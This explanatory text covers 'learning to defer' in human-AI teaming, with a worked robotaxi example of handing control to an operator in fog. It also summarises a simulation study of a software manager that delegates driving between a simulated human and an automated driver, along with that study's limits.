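Some researchers try to assign each decision to the person or the machine, whichever is likely to do better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a common approach called "learning to defer". The system either makes a prediction itself or passes the case to a person, and training penalises it for the errors of whichever one decides. It should therefore hand over the cases in which it predicts that the person will make less serious errors.

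Deferring to a person can help when a machine's average error rate is low but its error rate in some conditions is much higher. Suppose the robotaxi makes no false clears in good weather, but fog covers the junction 10% of the time and raises the rate to 0.5. The overall rate is 0.05, well below the limit of 0.15, and always trusting the car scores 0.4 on average. But in fog the car scores 0.6 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.4. Handing control in fog to the operator, who always stops, raises the overall average to 0.54. The operator sees no better than before, but stopping is the better choice when neither the car nor the operator has reliable information.

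Driving is harder to divide between a person and a machine than separate predictions are, because control has to pass between them while the car is moving. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) notes that research on learning to defer has mostly concerned single predictions, but Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) simulated continuous driving in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*. They trained a software "manager" to give control of a car to either a simulated human or a simulated automated driver. The two drivers differed only in what they could detect. The simulations included fog, darkness, blocked sensors and an automated driver that failed to recognise vehicles of a certain colour.

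The manager received a large reward if the car reached its destination and a large penalty if it didn't, with smaller penalties for taking longer and for switching control back and forth. At simulated crossroads and T-junctions, it avoided a collision whenever at least one of the drivers could have done so. It had up to 26 fewer avoidable collisions than a manager that chose at random in the same scenario. Random choice is a weak baseline, but the manager also did better than either driver alone, since each failed in some conditions that the other could handle.

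The simulation made the manager's job easier in two ways. It gave the manager a picture of what each driver could see, whereas a real car can track a person's eyes but can't be sure what they have noticed. Fuchs and colleagues also assumed that both drivers were always alert and could take over at once. If a real driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 m in that time, much farther than its stopping distance. If the car suddenly lost its sensing near a junction, it would therefore have to slow down by itself before the person could help.
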